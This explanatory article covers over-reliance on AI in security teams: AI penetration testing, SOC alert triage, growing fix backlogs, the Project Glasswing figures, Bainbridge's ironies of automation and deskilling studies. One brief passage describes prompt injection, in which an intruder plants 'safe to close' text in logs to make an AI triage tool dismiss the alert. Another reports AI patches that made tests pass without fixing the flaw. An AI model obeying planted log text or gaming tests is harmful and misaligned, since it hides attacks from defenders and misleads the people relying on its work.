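# Over-reliance on AI in security work, and the drills that keep human skills in use

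## What security teams hand to AI, and when dependence becomes a problem

Computer security teams protect an organisation by finding and repairing weaknesses in its systems and watching for intruders. Since about 2023 they have handed a growing share of this work to AI, mostly to large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) connected to scanners, log databases and other security tools. *Over-reliance* here means depending on these AI tools more than their accuracy or availability justifies, which can happen even though many of them are fast and good. It can lead teams to put too much money and attention into the work that AI has made easier, and people can lose, or never gain, the skills they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The usual remedy for lost skill is drills in which people do the work themselves or check the AI's work.

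### One flaw, from discovery to watch

A hypothetical company of 150 people sells appointment software to dental clinics. Once a year it pays an outside firm for a *penetration test*, a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined system and report how the testers got in. This year the testers log in as one clinic, change a number in the web address, and see another clinic's patient list.

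The company's engineers fix the flaw by adding the missing permission check, making sure the change breaks nothing else, and installing the corrected software (the *patch*) on every server, which takes nine days. Meanwhile, the *security operations centre*, or SOC, looks for anyone else using the same trick. The SOC is the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. At a company this size, it may be two people and a contractor. They write a rule that raises an alert when one account opens many patient lists in a row, then *triage* the alerts, deciding which are real threats and which they can close. Most come from a receptionist clicking quickly.

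A penetration test is a form of *offensive security*, which means attacking one's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes it from the cheaper vulnerability assessment, a mostly automatic scan that lists possible weaknesses without exploiting any. Larger organisations also keep a *red team* of people, or people with AI, who play a realistic attacker to test whether the SOC notices an intrusion.

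### What AI does in late 2026

AI can now do much of the testing. An AI *agent*, a language model that can operate other software, makes a plan, picks and runs a scanner, reads the output, revises the plan and repeats. The SANS Institute, a security training company, describes much AI-assisted testing as familiar techniques applied at scale, such as inspecting the parameters, comparing what logged-in and logged-out visitors can see, and watching how the application responds. Such checks can find flaws like the dental one. Happe and colleagues trace how quickly the agents improved. By 2025 research prototypes could match junior penetration testers, and in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Amazon has sold an autonomous testing service since March 2026.

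It is harder to say how many organisations use such agents, because the figures come from companies that sell tests. In Synack's *The New Standard*, 87% of organisations were planning, piloting or using AI agents for penetration testing. According to OODA Loop's *AI Decline?*, a brief on a June 2026 report by the testing firm Cobalt, the share willing to rely on AI-powered tests fell from 29% to 9% in a year. Both figures can be true, because a company can pilot an agent and like it without wanting it to be the only tester.

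AI can draft a security fix, but someone at the company must still decide when to install it and answer for the result if it takes down a booking system.

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) is a better survey for the SOC, with 444 responses from people who work in security monitoring and operations. It found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools. Only 36% said the tools were a defined part of their SOC's workflow, while another 43% used them anyway. The rest worked where the tools were prohibited or did not know. These figures call for some caution. The percentages count respondents, so the SANS Institute's web page is a little loose in saying "79% of SOCs". "AI or machine-learning tools" also includes older detection software, not just chatbots. The survey's sponsor, Horizon3.ai, sells automated penetration tests.

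Still, the 43% deserve attention. At the dental software company, one of them would be an analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot, reads a fluent explanation of why it is harmless, and closes the alert. Because nobody records that the chatbot was used, the company cannot later work out how often the chatbot was right, and nobody will think to include it when listing the tools the SOC could not do without. Crowley worries about "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

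*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review published in May, concludes that the evidence does not yet support letting AI make decisions alone in security-critical SOC work.

### Heavy use is not over-reliance

None of these figures measures over-reliance, because all 79% could be relying on their tools appropriately, with trust that matches each tool's actual reliability. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two mistakes that researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long distinguished: misuse, or over-reliance, and disuse, or under-reliance, which false alarms often cause. An analyst who rechecks by hand everything that a very accurate tool has closed is therefore also making a mistake, and wastes time.

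A security operations center (SOC) can over-rely on AI even if it uses little of it. For example, a SOC might use AI for only a tenth of its alerts, those about the payroll system, but never check the AI's verdicts and have nobody left who understands payroll. That SOC would be over-relying on AI. A SOC where AI handles 95% of alerts would not be, if an analyst re-examines a sample of the alerts the AI closed each week, so that the team knows its error rate, and the team completes a shift without AI twice a year.

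Availability matters as much as accuracy. Even a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000 is risky to depend on completely if the supplier can withdraw it tomorrow.

A narrower term is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, as the analyst with the chatbot might. It also produces errors of omission, in which people miss what the machine failed to flag, as when nobody looks at a server because no alert came from it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that experts also show the bias and that training and instructions had not prevented it. A team can over-rely on AI without automation bias if its analysts distrust the AI but no one is left who can do the job without it.

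### The two harms

*Crowding out* happens when AI-aided testing takes time, money or attention away from other necessary security work. Suppose the dental software company replaces its yearly test with a weekly AI one. The same two engineers, who already had a backlog of unfixed flaws, now get 52 lists of findings a year, and nobody finds time to check whether the backups can be restored. For *AI pentesting in 2026*, the vendor Pentest-Tools.com surveyed 158 practitioners who used AI-assisted tools in June 2026. Only 20.3% had a workflow for triaging large volumes of AI-generated findings. A more accurate AI would not solve this, because the engineers would have more to fix if every finding were correct.

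The other harm is loss of skill, which takes two forms that need different treatment. *Skill atrophy* is losing a skill through lack of practice. *Missed skill formation* is never acquiring the skill because AI did the work that used to teach it. An analyst who investigated intrusions by hand for ten years but has not done so for two probably needs a refresher. A colleague hired last year who has only ever read AI summaries needs to learn the skill for the first time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that such users may never develop the foundations of expertise. Their position paper draws on research in many fields and gives a reason to look for the problem in a SOC, but it does not measure the problem there.

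On an ordinary day lost skill costs nothing that anyone can see. The bill arrives in one of three situations:

1. **The AI is unavailable.** The supplier has an outage, the budget for it runs out, or a government intervenes, as when a US order took two Anthropic models out of use in June 2026. At least everyone knows that the tool has gone. People have to do the work themselves, at once, and probably slowly.
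2. **The AI is wrong.** It invents a flaw or misses a real one. Nothing looks amiss, so the skill that counts is checking, and the analyst has to exercise it without knowing which of the day's verdicts needs it.
3. **An attacker has manipulated the AI.** Happe and colleagues note that AI testing tools are open to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. An intruder at the dental software company might put "scheduled backup test, safe to close" into a field that ends up in the logs.

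Reviewing a sample of an AI tool's past verdicts gives a fair idea of how often it makes ordinary errors. An attacker who manipulates the tool, however, causes an error on the alert that would reveal the attack, so a good record over the past year is poor evidence that the tool is right about that alert.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the standard explanation of why people's skills have faded just when they need them. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

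A designer who sees the human operator as slow and unreliable automates every task possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, plus the duty of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Because the easy tasks tend to be automated first, the operator now handles rare, hard cases. The operator also gets less practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. The knowledge needed in unusual situations develops only through using it and seeing how one's decisions turn out. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may therefore lack the experience to take over. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

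Something similar happens in the SOC. The receptionist alerts were dull, but an analyst who worked through hundreds of them learned what normal activity at a dental clinic looks like at eight in the morning. Once AI closes them all, the analyst sees four alerts a week, all of them strange, and has little sense of normal activity to compare them with. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an analyst who has to take over suddenly during an outage doesn't get that time.

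Watching the machine is also hard, because people cannot keep up effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also predicted missed skill formation. The automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, and later generations would not have those skills. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. A company that cuts its training budget because it has bought a better AI tool is making a mistake, at least for any skill it still expects its staff to use.

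It is unclear how far Bainbridge's argument carries over to security. Bainbridge supported it with scattered experiments and did not measure anyone's decline. The clearest examples concern the physical control of a process, but that may not weaken the case, since *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites research in which cognitive and accuracy-based skills decayed faster than physical ones. A better objection comes from Bainbridge's own paper: operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and a SOC has many alarms. Whether analysts get that practice depends on which alerts still reach them, and whether they investigate those alerts or just approve what the AI wrote.

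Bainbridge's 1983 argument also rests on a premise that has aged, that machines take the easy cases because they cannot do the hard ones. An AI agent that can complete a 32-step network attack is taking hard cases too. People are then left with the cases where the AI is absent, mistaken or deceived, which may be hard or trivially easy. They get no more practice for these than for the hard cases Bainbridge described.

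Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, giving them a simulator. The SOC equivalent is the *AI-off drill*, a planned exercise where a team works with some or all of its AI tools switched off. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That warning is a problem for teams that want to use *planted errors*, which are deliberately wrong AI verdicts placed among real ones to see whether people notice.

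### An early industry statement

In August 2024 the Cloud Security Alliance (2024), an industry body that publishes standards and certifications for cloud computing, released a report called *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Offensive Security*. The report is mostly enthusiastic, though it cautions that AI is no "silver bullet" and that people should check its output. It covers over-reliance on AI in one row of a table. In the official Chinese edition, *AI 应用于进攻性安全*, Lundqvist, Chopra and colleagues (2025) write in that row that depending too much on AI-assisted offensive security may lead an organisation to neglect other necessary security practices. They recommend regular drills and scenario training with both AI and human elements, to keep people ready and competent. Elsewhere they warn that relying too heavily on automated tools of any kind can make testers miss flaws and chase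 false alarms.

They do not list loss of skill as a risk. They expect AI to free experienced testers for harder work and to let less experienced people run complex tests, and they count both as benefits. But the second might also keep less experienced people from developing the skills themselves.

The remedy in this row is an odd match for the problem. The problem is that other security work gets crowded out, and the remedy is what security teams would call a *mixed exercise*, a scenario in which people and AI systems both take part, as attackers, defenders or both. Such an exercise might well reveal that nobody has patched the booking server, but it would take up an afternoon without giving the two engineers any extra time to patch it. Drills suit lost skill better, a harm the table leaves out, while dealing with neglected work requires someone to look at where the hours and money have gone.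 Lundqvist and colleagues cite no evidence that the drills work, and they do not specify how often to hold them or which skills to practise, though that may be too much to expect of one row in a table.

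## Checking what AI-aided attack testing has pushed aside

AI can produce a list of possible flaws very cheaply, but someone still has to read the list. Daniel Stenberg leads the project behind curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he quotes a calculation by the vendor Contrast Security. An AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spends half an hour on each, reading them all costs $128,000, before any fixes. Contrast sells security tools, but its half-hour estimate may well be too low, because curl's maintainers need hours to days to assess one report. Once they have confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick. A company that runs the software must then test and install the fix, which took the dental software company nine days.

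Easily produced findings do harm mainly because a team usually can't ignore them. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the AI-aided reports curl receives are typically accurate, if wordy, so ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws. The project discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the CVE programme, which runs the public catalogue of known software flaws, has an appeals process, and someone else would record the flaw if curl refused to.

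A finding in a company's ticket system draws staff time in a similar way. It has a date, a severity and an owner, and if an intruder later uses the flaw, the ticket proves that the company knew. Nobody opens a ticket when a month passes without anyone trying to restore a backup. Managers who must justify their spending can also report 150 findings far more easily than a break-in that did not happen. So staff can end up spending more time on findings and less on testing backups, without anyone deciding that backups matter less.

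The volume of reports can rise very fast. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that a security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week. During one stretch in October 2026, about ten new reports arrived each day (Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026), roughly twenty times the earlier rate.

### The Glasswing figures

The largest public record of flaws found and fixed comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. In its update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, because finding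 them had become much easier. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches.

A message on a mailing list at Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes that day's totals from Anthropic's public dashboard: 1,596 flaws disclosed across 281 projects, and 97 patched. "Disclosed" means that Anthropic had told the maintainers privately and the details were not yet public.

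VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has followed the project more sceptically. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published in November, it counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), citing the same analysis in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard shows more fixes for the same date (Anthropic, 2026).

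| Date and count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| 2 November, VulnCheck's count from the ledger | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The low share of fixes in the last column may not reflect neglect, because maintainers had had little time to act. The Cloud Security Alliance described the May figures as a remediation rate of roughly 6%. By industry convention, the finder of a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it. On 22 May, only 45 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, many maintainers still had most of that time left.

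The same problem affects the November figures. In an earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found about 2,300 reported findings in the ledger in early September. By 2 November there were about 5,080, so more than half of the reports were probably less than 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches belonged to the older reports, maintainers would have patched only about 27% of those, well under half.

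Some fixes also go unrecorded. Maintainers can ship a patch without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to search for it. This may explain part of the gap between 629 and 217. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, compared the two counts and found that 217 of the 629 patched flaws are also marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck pointed out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. Over the same two months, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected poor record-keeping. That may also be right, since Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed".

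Not every unfixed flaw is worth fixing soon. In November curl's maintainers sorted 45 supposed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends AI findings to open-source projects without a human check. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it warned about. The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, so more might have passed a year earlier. The result doesn't really conflict with the 94.2% true positive rate that Anthropic's dashboard gives for findings reviewed by outside security firms, because 41 of curl's 45 findings did point to something wrong, though most of those problems posed no danger to anyone.

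There are still reasons to worry. Anthropic conceded in May that the number of patches was low partly because the security ecosystem is overloaded. Flaws listed as patched on its dashboard have a fix available, but many users may not have installed it. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and found it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. It also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. This leaves outsiders little to check, though it also protects users until the disclosure window closes.

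### Whether AI testing caused any neglect

None of these counts shows that AI testing caused anyone to neglect other security work. Anthropic and VulnCheck counted flaws and patches, but neither recorded what maintainers stopped doing to deal with them. The maintainers also received these reports from outside, whereas a company that buys an AI testing tool chooses how much to scan and pays the people who fix the flaws. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Security, its scanning tool for companies, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and said this was fast largely because they were repairing their own code.

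The available evidence is testimony. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026 that it had become hard to make room for developing curl amid the reports. In October the team had stopped work on pending reports for a few days to get a release out, according to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026. This is a kind of crowding out, but it mostly affected the development of new features, and the project still found time to improve its performance tests. We can infer little from it about whether a hospital or a bank that runs AI penetration tests does fewer restore tests.

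A convincing study would follow similar organisations that adopted AI testing at different times and compare their hours and overdue work before and after adoption. Until someone does that, the idea that AI testing crowds out other security work is plausible but unproven, and a team has to check its own records to see whether this has happened.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company has four engineers who each fix ten flaws a month. Its two testers find 30 flaws a month by hand. Three of the engineers fix those, and the fourth spends the month restoring backups and closing the accounts of people who have left.

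The testers then start using AI and confirm 150 flaws a month. All four engineers now work only on fixes and complete 40 a month. The backlog grows by 110 flaws a month, or 1,320 in a year, which would take 33 months to clear even if the testers found no more. The testing has also crowded out the fourth engineer's previous work, which has stopped and is not counted in the backlog.

Moving people from finding to fixing changes the numbers a great deal, assuming that everyone is equally good at both jobs:

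| Testers | Engineers fixing | Found per month | Fixed per month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 40 | 1,320 |
| 1 | 5 | 75 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 5.3 | 53 | 53 | about 0 |

In the middle row, moving one tester slows the growth of the backlog by 85 flaws a month, but only ten of those are extra fixes. The other 75 are still in the software, and the company hasn't found them. A manager can meet a target for a smaller backlog by switching off the scanner, so it's better to judge the team by the serious flaws it has fixed and how long each one had been in the backlog.

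The table also assumes that fewer testers means fewer findings. If the AI runs automatically on a schedule, findings will keep arriving with nobody to check them, so someone also has to scale back the scanning.

The bottleneck may be checking findings rather than fixing them. If the 150 were raw AI findings and resembled curl's batch, only about 17 would be vulnerabilities, and the four engineers could fix those with time to spare. But assessing 150 findings would take 75 hours a month at half an hour each, and 600 hours at four hours each, which is nearly four people's full-time work. A team therefore needs to count findings awaiting assessment separately from confirmed flaws awaiting a fix. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl project separates them with labels on each report. A new report is labelled "ASSESS", and the maintainers replace that label with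 a severity or "NONE" once they have assessed it.

### Reasons to think the backlog matters less

AI also writes patches, which can help clear the backlog it creates. Some of the patches that came with curl's 45 findings were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, of the password-manager company 1Password, tested two models on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and broke nothing else. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that made the tests pass without removing the cause.

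The success rate on ordinary flaws today is probably higher, because the six flaws were hard and the models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, have newer successors. Large suppliers are also patching faster. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches, The Next Web reported. In the example above, AI would have to raise each engineer's output from ten fixes a month to nearly 38 just to stop the backlog growing. That may be achievable for small code changes, but it seems less likely for changes that need a night-time restart of the booking system and someone on hand in case it fails.

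A better objection is that attackers use very few of the flaws on record. VulnCheck puts the share near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Of the 442 CVE entries that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, it knows of two that attackers have exploited. In the example, the team finds 1,800 flaws a year, and 1.4% of those is about 25. If the team could include those 25 in its 480 fixes, it would lose very little by leaving the other 1,320 unfixed.

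The result then depends on how well the team ranks its findings. If it picks at random, it fixes about seven of the 25 and leaves 18 open. The AI's own severity ratings may not help much, because it rates most findings as serious. Garrity found that, of the Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The 1.4% is also an average over published flaws, mostly in products that many organisations use. The dental company's patient-list flaw is in its own web application and will probably never enter the catalogue, so nobody knows the comparable figure for flaws like that.

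The objection is also a reason not to take time from work on backups, because if most findings are harmless, fixing them is a poor use of that time.

Another argument is that attackers will find the flaws anyway. Stenberg takes this view of curl's 45 findings, saying that someone else with a capable model would probably have found and reported the same flaws if the project had not asked for a scan. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence that others find flaws first than the 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which VulnCheck has cited. VulnCheck seems to have misread that figure, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

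This is a good reason to look for flaws, but not to look faster than the company can fix them, since an attacker can still use a flaw that is number 900 on the company's list. Some protections also work against flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's own advice in May was to shorten patch cycles and get basic controls right, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough logs, because these controls don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time. A team with more findings than it can handle is likely to neglect these practices.

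### Auditing the neglected work

The audit checks whether other security work has suffered since AI testing began, and whether the testing is the likely reason. Someone other than the person who bought the tool should run the audit. The table lists the practices most at risk, with something to count for each.

| Practice | What it involves | Signs that it has slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | Knowing which machines, programs and accounts exist | Servers on the network that are missing from the list |
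| Patching | Installing corrected software | Serious patches past their deadline, and the age of the oldest |
| Access control | Deciding who can reach what | Live accounts of people who have left |
| Backups and recovery | Keeping copies and being able to use them | Months since anyone restored a whole system |
| Detection | Collecting logs and writing rules that reveal an intruder | Systems that send no logs, rules that no longer work |
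| Threat modelling | Working out who might attack a system, and how, while designing it | New features that went live without it |
| Tests of staff and business processes | For example, trying to talk a clerk into changing a supplier's bank details | Months since the last test |

An AI agent may be excellent at probing a web application and still leave the last row untested, because it doesn't phone staff.

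1. **Choose two periods.** Compare the six months before AI testing began with the latest six months. Leave out the first weeks after adoption, when setting up the tool takes extra time.
2. **Count the hours.** Use tickets, calendars and contractors' invoices, and ask people to estimate the rest. Reading AI findings needs a line of its own, since staff often log it as "testing" or don't log it. Include the time spent on drills, which can crowd out patching too.
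3. **Count the overdue work.** Reconstruct what was overdue at the end of each period, and how old it was. The age matters because ten patches that are a week late are less worrying than one that is a year late.
4. **Read the two counts together.** Fewer hours and more overdue work suggest crowding out. Fewer hours with nothing overdue may just mean that the team has become more efficient. If the hours have held steady and overdue work has still grown, the company has probably taken on more systems than its staff can look after.
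5. **Look for other causes.** People leave, budgets shrink and companies buy other companies. Ask the staff what they stopped doing, when, and why.

At the dental software company, the two engineers have 80 hours a month between them for security. They spent 20 of those hours on test findings before the weekly AI tests began, and now they spend 55. Patching has fallen from 20 hours to 10, but no patch is overdue, because they automated the installation in the spring. Nobody has restored a backup in 14 months, although company policy requires this every three months. Nine former employees still have working accounts, up from one.

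AI-aided attack testing seems to have crowded out the backup restore tests, especially if the engineers remember cancelling one to deal with that week's findings. It may not explain the nine stray accounts. If the office manager who used to send the list of leavers retired in March, the company would have those accounts with or without AI. The experience of two engineers at one company can't prove the cause, but the company should restore a backup this month regardless.

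### Setting a limit on new findings

A team that keeps falling behind on fixes needs a rule for when to stop looking for new flaws. The simplest rule is based on how long a confirmed flaw may wait. If engineers fix the oldest flaws first, the wait is roughly the backlog divided by the number of fixes per month, so a team that fixes 40 a month and has a backlog of 80 has a two-month wait. If the team wants serious flaws fixed within a month, its limit is 40 open ones. Above that limit, it pauses routine AI scans but keeps scanning code that is new or exposed to the internet. It resumes routine scans when the backlog falls to, say, 20, because resuming just below 40 would mean switching the scanner on and off every few days.

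The backlog of findings awaiting assessment should also have a limit, measured in hours of work. If each finding takes half an hour to assess, 150 findings take 75 hours. A team with only 40 hours to spare should scan about half as much.

Others already work with limits of this sort. Anthropic says in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity, a sensible test for any team about to buy more scanning. The curl project now limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes. Stenberg also announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports during July.

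Few companies could safely copy the July pause. If a customer discovers that one clinic can read another's patient records, the company has to hear about it that day. The limit should therefore apply only to the team's own searching, never to outside warnings or signs of an actual attack.

Confirming a finding before an engineer sees it also helps. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-aided search for flaws in open-source projects, checks each finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That share is far higher than Glasswing's, though the numbers are small and KIberblick is describing its own service. Checking first also slows the flow of reports, which helps an overloaded team.

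The limit frees up time, but staff will go back to spending it on the findings unless someone assigns it to other work. At the dental company, that means scheduling a restore test, assigning it to a named engineer, and not cancelling it because of that week's scan results.

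## Judging how far AI use erodes skill

An audit of hours and overdue work that would find an untested backup won't find a lost skill, because people who use AI still close their tickets. With AI, a strong analyst and a weak one may even write the same case notes. The difference shows only when they work without it, so a useful study has to take the AI away at some point and test what people can do.

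The right comparison depends on whether the harm is skill atrophy or missed skill formation. For atrophy, researchers can compare a person's unaided work before AI arrived with their unaided work after using it for a while. That doesn't work for missed skill formation, because a trainee might improve steadily while using AI and still end up far behind where ordinary practice would have taken them. Researchers instead need to compare learners who train with AI to learners who train without it, and test both groups without AI.

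Companies collect little data on whether people are gaining new skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption make it much easier to see how people use the skills they have than whether they are gaining new ones.

### Experienced doctors without their AI

The closest measured evidence on skill atrophy comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools analyze the video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

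In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

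This was an observational study, though some accounts call it a randomised trial. It was carried out at centres taking part in a randomised trial, in which the date of each examination decided whether the AI was on or off. Nobody randomly chose which doctors would get used to AI, so the before-and-after comparison has no control group, and anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop.

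The number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after the tool arrived (odds ratio 0.69). But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, which limits how well any adjustment can work.

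The examinations done with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn, though the difference could be due to chance. Across twenty earlier randomised trials, such tools raised detection by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the patients in early 2022 had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that doctors in the earlier trials had also been doing worse on their examinations without AI, which made the AI look better than it was.

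Even if the drop is real, the doctors may not have lost skill. They did 648 examinations without AI in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one, so they were still getting plenty of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. That would be a lapse of effort rather than skill atrophy. The result also casts doubt on whether AI-off drills will solve the problem, since these doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations and their detection rate still fell.

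In June 2026 a Norwegian trial produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, done before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

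| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations the study counted, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A deskilling effect might therefore be real but temporary. An AI outage in a SOC looks more like the Polish case, because it affects people who were using the AI shortly before.

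The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest decline among the experienced doctors. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. An average of 17 months passed between that group's first and last phases, and the trial had no group that trained without AI to show whether they might have improved more without it. The trial is therefore better evidence against atrophy than against missed skill formation.

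The October 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether AI use erodes skill, and treated it as an early signal. Given the Norwegian result as well, the evidence that AI causes skill atrophy in experts is thin. Older research on pilots' manual flying concerns a different kind of automation.

### Programmers learning something new

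The evidence on missed skill formation is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to use AI or not. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could produce the complete answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

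According to Anthropic, where the study was done, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the gap is large, and chance alone would produce one that size about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished roughly two minutes sooner, which could easily be luck, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

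The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them themselves. The researchers had not planned to compare scores by question type, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall score.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half of each group reported at least seven years of coding. The participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so experienced people can also miss out on learning new skills when they use AI. An analyst with ten years in a SOC who knows a new cloud platform only through AI summaries may never learn to investigate it.

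Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
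| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Took the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those who had no AI, and they worked quickly. This table is too weak a basis for a training policy, because the groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises firmer evidence for the same idea, from a randomised experiment in school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided scores, while a version designed to support their learning largely avoided the harm.

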